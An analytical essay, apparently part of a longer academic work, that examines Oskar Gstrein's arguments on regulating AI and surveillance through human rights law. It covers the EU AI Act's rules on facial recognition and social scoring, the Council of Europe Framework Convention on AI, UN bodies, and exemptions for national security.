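If the police want to find a missing child by scanning faces at a large railway station, they need cameras, software and a connection to their database installed beforehand. During the search, the system scans the face of everyone who passes. The equipment stays after the child is safe, and adding another name to the list takes almost no effort. Officials may then want to look for petty thieves or known protesters. Gstrein thought it highly likely that airports, metro stations and football stadiums would get permanent systems, and he saw a risk of abuse without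 very strict oversight.

The Act adopted in 2024 keeps the exceptions but adds safeguards. A country must first pass its own law to permit such searches. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. They can search for a suspect only if the offence is on a list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the draft. The Act also bans companies from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, as the American firm Clearview AI did.

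These rules make the misuse Gstrein feared unlawful in many cases, but they regulate each search and do not stop a city from installing the equipment. The Act also treats searching recorded footage as high-risk rather than banned, so the Omnibus has most likely postponed the rules for it. Gstrein's prediction of permanent systems is less certain. London's police, who are outside the EU, have mostly used live face recognition from vans, though they began testing fixed cameras in Croydon in 2025. But a van is little help in finding a missing child when nobody knows where to look, so the exception for missing people creates pressure for a wider network.

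### Social scoring and credit scoring

The draft also banned public authorities from scoring people's general trustworthiness, but allowed credit scoring as a high-risk use. Gstrein doubted this would work. In his account, Chinese social credit systems depend heavily on private credit scoring and gradually add other data. He could imagine something similar in Europe if someone combined financial transactions with records of how people use government services online.

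The final Act addresses much of this. The ban now also covers private companies. It applies when a score based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A bank can still score a borrower on missed repayments, but a landlord who turned someone away because of a score built from their social media posts would probably break the law. Borderline cases will depend on what counts as "unrelated". The Commission's Omnibus proposal does not change the bans on social scoring and live face recognition.

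The GDPR also limits credit scoring. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Gstrein's doubt about social scoring is therefore weaker today than his point about cameras.

### Assessments, participation and proof

Gstrein cautiously supports human rights impact assessments, in which an organisation examines whom a system could harm before using it. The GDPR already requires a similar exercise for risky uses of data, but Gstrein reports that critics find its method vague. He describes a broader model by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, which also covers ethical and social effects. He hopes such work will lead to more inclusive ways of designing AI.

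The final AI Act requires public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems, including banks that score borrowers, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, which partly meets Gstrein's concern. But they do not have to consult those groups, and the Act does not expressly forbid them to use a system after an unfavourable assessment. Most private employers do not have to carry out an assessment.

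Gstrein endorses the principle of public participation, but on the details he mostly reports other people's ideas, such as the "citizens' juries" in Lilian Edwards's proposals for the AI Act. He does not say whether a jury should be able to block a system or only comment on it. He also mentions a campaign to ban face recognition in public spaces, whose official petition to the EU did not collect enough signatures.

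Gstrein reports the most demanding proposal, by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, without endorsing it. They want "unlawfulness by default" for some AI. Before selling such a system, developers would have to show that it does not discriminate, decide unfairly or produce inaccurate results. The AI Act's conformity assessments require less, since they mainly concern data, documentation and oversight. EU equality law also shifts the burden of proof, but only after a rejected applicant has presented facts that suggest discrimination.

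The proposal would help applicants who cannot inspect the software that rejected them. It would also be expensive for small developers, and no test can rule out every unfair result. Legislators would have to limit it to the riskiest uses.

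## Can the Council of Europe and the United Nations supply the rules?

Gstrein expects more from the Council of Europe than from the United Nations. But he reached that view while studying surveillance and data protection and has written little about the Council's AI treaty, so applying his reasoning to AI requires some inference.

### Two proposals for rules on surveillance

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how widely governments were spying on digital communications. Many states reacted by trying to bring data under national control. In *Mapping power and jurisdiction on the internet*, Gstrein (2020) asks whether international rules based on human rights could stop the internet from breaking apart, and analyses two proposals.

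Brad Smith of Microsoft proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" in 2017. States would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, to report software flaws to the vendor instead of stockpiling them, and to show restraint with cyberweapons. Gstrein was wary of Microsoft because it had won a $10 billion cloud contract from the Pentagon (later cancelled) and had backed an American law that eased government access to data across borders. Still, he thought a company with customers everywhere had a real interest in checks on state surveillance.

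The other proposal was a draft treaty, the "Working Draft Legal Instrument on Government-led Surveillance and Privacy". Joseph Cannataci, the first UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, presented it to the Human Rights Council in March 2018. It would require states to pass a specific law, with oversight, safeguards and remedies, for any surveillance except that of military personnel.

Gstrein had come to Groningen to work with Cannataci, who produced the draft together with an EU-funded research project called MAPPING. Gstrein reports that much of the research behind his article took place in that project. He does not say in the article whether he wrote any of the draft, which he calls a "modest step" towards consensus.

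### Why he thinks global rules unlikely

Gstrein's main reason is that states do not share the concepts they would need. Most would agree that surveillance should be "necessary and proportionate", but they understand the phrase differently. The draft proposed a three-step test: a measure must help achieve its purpose, be the least invasive one available, and sacrifice only what is acceptable. Two governments could apply this test to a plan to scan every message in a city after a bombing and still disagree about whether the sacrifice was acceptable.

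He also doubted that states would give up enough power. Under Article 16 of the draft, a new international body would handle requests for data held in another country, and a "Human Rights Defender" would represent the people affected. Gstrein pointed out that even the EU's members had not planned such a central authority among themselves. Other scholars had suggested a UN privacy agency, which he considered almost impossible politically.

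The second reason is stronger than the first. The drafters of the European Convention on Human Rights also left "necessary in a democratic society" undefined in 1950, and the court in Strasbourg has defined the phrase case by case. Gstrein partly concedes this when he writes that states that cannot agree on definitions need at least an institution with the authority to decide. The UN has no human rights court, and better definitions would not make governments willing to create one.

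### Convention 108 and "blocs of trust"

Gstrein recommends "blocs of trust", meaning regional treaties that other states can join or copy into their own law. His examples are two Council of Europe treaties, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and Convention 108 on data protection.

Convention 108 dates from 1981 and obliges each party to put basic data protection principles into national law. Gstrein and Zwitter (2021), in *Extraterritorial application of the GDPR*, describe it as the only binding international treaty that could harmonise high data protection standards globally. Part of its appeal is that the modernised version of 2018, Convention 108+, is less demanding than the GDPR but much more concrete than the short article on privacy in the UN's 1966 covenant. Each state writes its own legislation, and states outside Europe can join, as Uruguay did in 2013.

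Progress has been slow, though. Gstrein and Zwitter counted 30 signatures and 13 ratifications of Convention 108+ in September 2021, and in 2025 it still lacked the 38 ratifications it needed to take effect. Gstrein also cited research suggesting that Latin American and African countries would find it hard to meet the requirements, and that most Asian countries would find it even harder. He also warned that under his own proposal the internet might split into regions instead of nations.

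### What the Framework Convention on AI requires

The Council of Europe used much the same method for AI. Its Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that protect human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability throughout the life of an AI system. Each party must also have a process for finding and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to impose a moratorium or ban on some uses.

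Suppose a city government uses software to rank job applicants. If the system could significantly affect human rights, the state would have to ensure that the city documents it. A rejected applicant should be able to complain to an authority and, where appropriate, get enough information to contest the decision.

States have much freedom in how they do this. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) states that the treaty creates no new human rights and that a party can rely on existing laws, administrative measures or even non-binding guidance. A country with strong equality and data protection law might have to change little. The treaty could matter more in a country that has never asked its public offices to assess the systems they use.

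Enforcement of the treaty is weak. Each party reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but no court enforces the treaty. People in the Council's member states can still apply to the European Court of Human Rights if an AI system violates their rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

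The Framework Convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories: the EU, fifteen Council of Europe members outside the EU, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. Switzerland is one candidate, and its path to ratification was on the agenda of a conference in Zurich in September, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

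Gstrein has said little about the treaty. In their 2024 article, Gstrein and colleagues list it beside the work of the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They consider the AI Act more prominent because it is broad, more detailed and legally binding. The Act is more detailed, but being legally binding does little to distinguish it from the treaty, which will also bind its parties once it is in force.

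The treaty takes its definition of AI from the OECD, and the AI Act's definition is very similar. In 2020 Gstrein blamed the failure of global rules on a lack of common concepts, so by his standard a shared definition is progress. But AI was probably the easiest concept to agree on, and each government still decides for itself which measures are "appropriate".

### The United Nations in 2026

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, neither of which can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. They summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in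 July 2026 and New York in 2027.

Ana Brian Nougrères, a Uruguayan lawyer, has been the UN Special Rapporteur on privacy since 2021. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI the same year. The Security Council could in principle impose duties on every state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

The UN's most useful binding rules on AI are older treaties that do not mention it. A state that has joined the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must respect privacy whether an officer or an algorithm reads people's messages.

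Gstrein would probably not want to give the UN much more power over technology. He recalls a 2012 conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, at which a coalition led by Western countries blocked an attempt to put governments in charge of the internet because it feared that repressive regimes would gain too much control. He and Zwitter also warn that single powerful actors can undermine sincere debate at the UN. Scholars who want the UN to lead on AI, such as Beduschi, have to answer this worry, because the UN's members include almost every government, even those that violate human rights the most.

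The scientific panel avoids much of this problem because it makes no rules. If Gstrein is right that shared concepts have to come before global regulation, the panel may be more useful than another draft treaty.

### Human rights law binds states, but companies build most AI

Gstrein and Zwitter accept the premise of this objection and note that it is hard for a state to protect people from harm caused outside its territory. Avbelj, in *Human Rights Protection in Algorithmic Society*, adds that AI is shifting power from public institutions to private companies, which do not answer to voters. Avbelj presents the Framework Convention as a fitting response because it is also addressed to private actors.

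That overstates what the treaty does. It places every duty on the state and treats companies in two ways. If a company acts on behalf of a public authority, the state must apply the treaty to it in full. For all other companies, the state must "address risks and impacts", but it can do so either by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's handling of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. During the talks, the United States reportedly wanted to leave companies out unless a state chose to include them.

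The declarations governments have filed show how much discretion the compromise leaves them. Norway will apply the principles to private actors, while Ukraine will take other, unspecified measures. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act, so its treaty commitment on companies adds little to a law it already had. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that the lack of clarity could jeopardise the treaty's whole aim, because the private sector develops and uses so much AI.

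The objection does not defeat the human rights approach, because states can have a duty to people to pass laws that bind companies. But it shows that protection depends on which state has to act. The EU can fine an American developer that wants to sell in its market. Uruguay has signed the same treaty as the EU but has far less leverage, and the United States has not ratified it.

The UN has not solved this problem. Its 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights expect companies to respect human rights, but they are voluntary, and states have been negotiating a binding treaty on business since 2014.

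Another option is to cooperate with companies. The Council of Europe has signed an agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the age of AI (Council of Europe, 2026). *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement* (Daws, 2026) reported this on 7 October. Smith, who had proposed the Digital Geneva Convention, represented Microsoft. The Council may gain expertise from the agreement, but it is no substitute for a regulator, and the doubts Gstrein raised in 2020 about Microsoft's motives seem equally relevant here.

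### Do "universal" rules carry European power?

The most effective way to regulate a foreign company is to apply domestic law abroad, as the EU does with the GDPR. Gstrein and Zwitter object to relying on this. They distinguish a power-based approach, which spreads rules through economic and political weight, from a value-based strategy, which depends on free consent and a shared belief in the rules. They consider the Brussels effect power-based.

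After people in Europe won the right to have some search results about them removed, the French data protection authority wanted Google to remove the links from every version of its search engine. A French decision would then have determined what someone in Brazil could find. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal, but left national authorities some discretion. Gstrein and Zwitter conclude that the EU raises false hopes when it presents such rights as universal, because its authorities cannot enforce them everywhere.

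They also doubt that power reliably protects values. It works only while the EU has the economic weight and still wants strong data protection. If either changed, a "Beijing effect" might influence companies instead.

Gstrein and Zwitter admit that their distinction is partly too neat. The GDPR has improved data protection in many countries, and Ryngaert and Taylor point out in *The GDPR as Global Data Protection Regulation* that states act alone because no global regulator exists. States also do not always consent to treaties freely. Under the GDPR, the European Commission should consider a country's accession to Convention 108 when deciding whether personal data can flow there easily. A government might therefore join the convention, the value-based treaty Gstrein and Zwitter prefer, to gain access to the European market.

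The drafting of these treaties did not represent all regions equally. Cannataci's team held its ten consultation meetings in Europe and the United States, and Gstrein concedes that critics could object to the draft's heavy European influence. By the Council's count, eleven non-European states took part in the talks on the Framework Convention, but none was African and Japan was the only one from East or South Asia. A state that did not take part now needs an invitation from the Council's Committee of Ministers to join.

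This is a good argument for involving more countries earlier, but a weaker one against the rights themselves. Brazil and Germany brought the resolution on digital privacy to the General Assembly in 2013, after Snowden's revelations. Gstrein and Zwitter also cite research showing that most data protection laws in the G20 group of large economies contain something like the right to be forgotten. People outside Europe want protection from surveillance too, and the dispute is mostly about who writes and enforces the rules.

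### Military and national security uses

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The main legal reason is that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states. For example, an intelligence service that used live face recognition only for national security would not need the independent approval that the Act requires police to obtain.

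Gstrein and Zwitter noticed a similar imbalance in data protection. In 2020 the Court of Justice struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States, partly because of American surveillance programmes. The Court had no power to review a member state's intelligence service in the same way. Later that year, however, it limited the data that governments can make telecoms companies store or hand over, so EU law does restrict some state surveillance that relies on those companies.

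The Framework Convention leaves most of the gap open. It does not cover national defence. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although these must still comply with international human rights law. Opinio Juris calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that it covers any type of entity, which would include a private contractor working for an intelligence service.

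The Council of Europe's older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, does more to constrain states. It allows them to restrict privacy for national security, but they must justify the restriction, and the European Court of Human Rights can reject their reasons. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the court held that Britain's bulk interception of communications violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it. An intelligence service that used AI to sort the intercepted messages would face the same requirements. The court can do much less about weapons, because its jurisdiction over fighting abroad is contested and its judgments come years after the events.

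The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue deal only with non-military AI. A separate group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons for years and has until the end of 2026 to work out elements of a possible agreement. It decides by consensus, so one military power can block a result. Armies must still follow the laws of war, whatever weapon they use, but neither the UN nor the Council of Europe has produced binding rules specifically for military AI.

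Cannataci's draft would have covered intelligence services, but states never opened negotiations on it. The Framework Convention, which exempts those services, has 21 signatories. Gstrein's "blocs of trust" may be easier to build than a global treaty partly because governments can leave out the powers they most want to keep.
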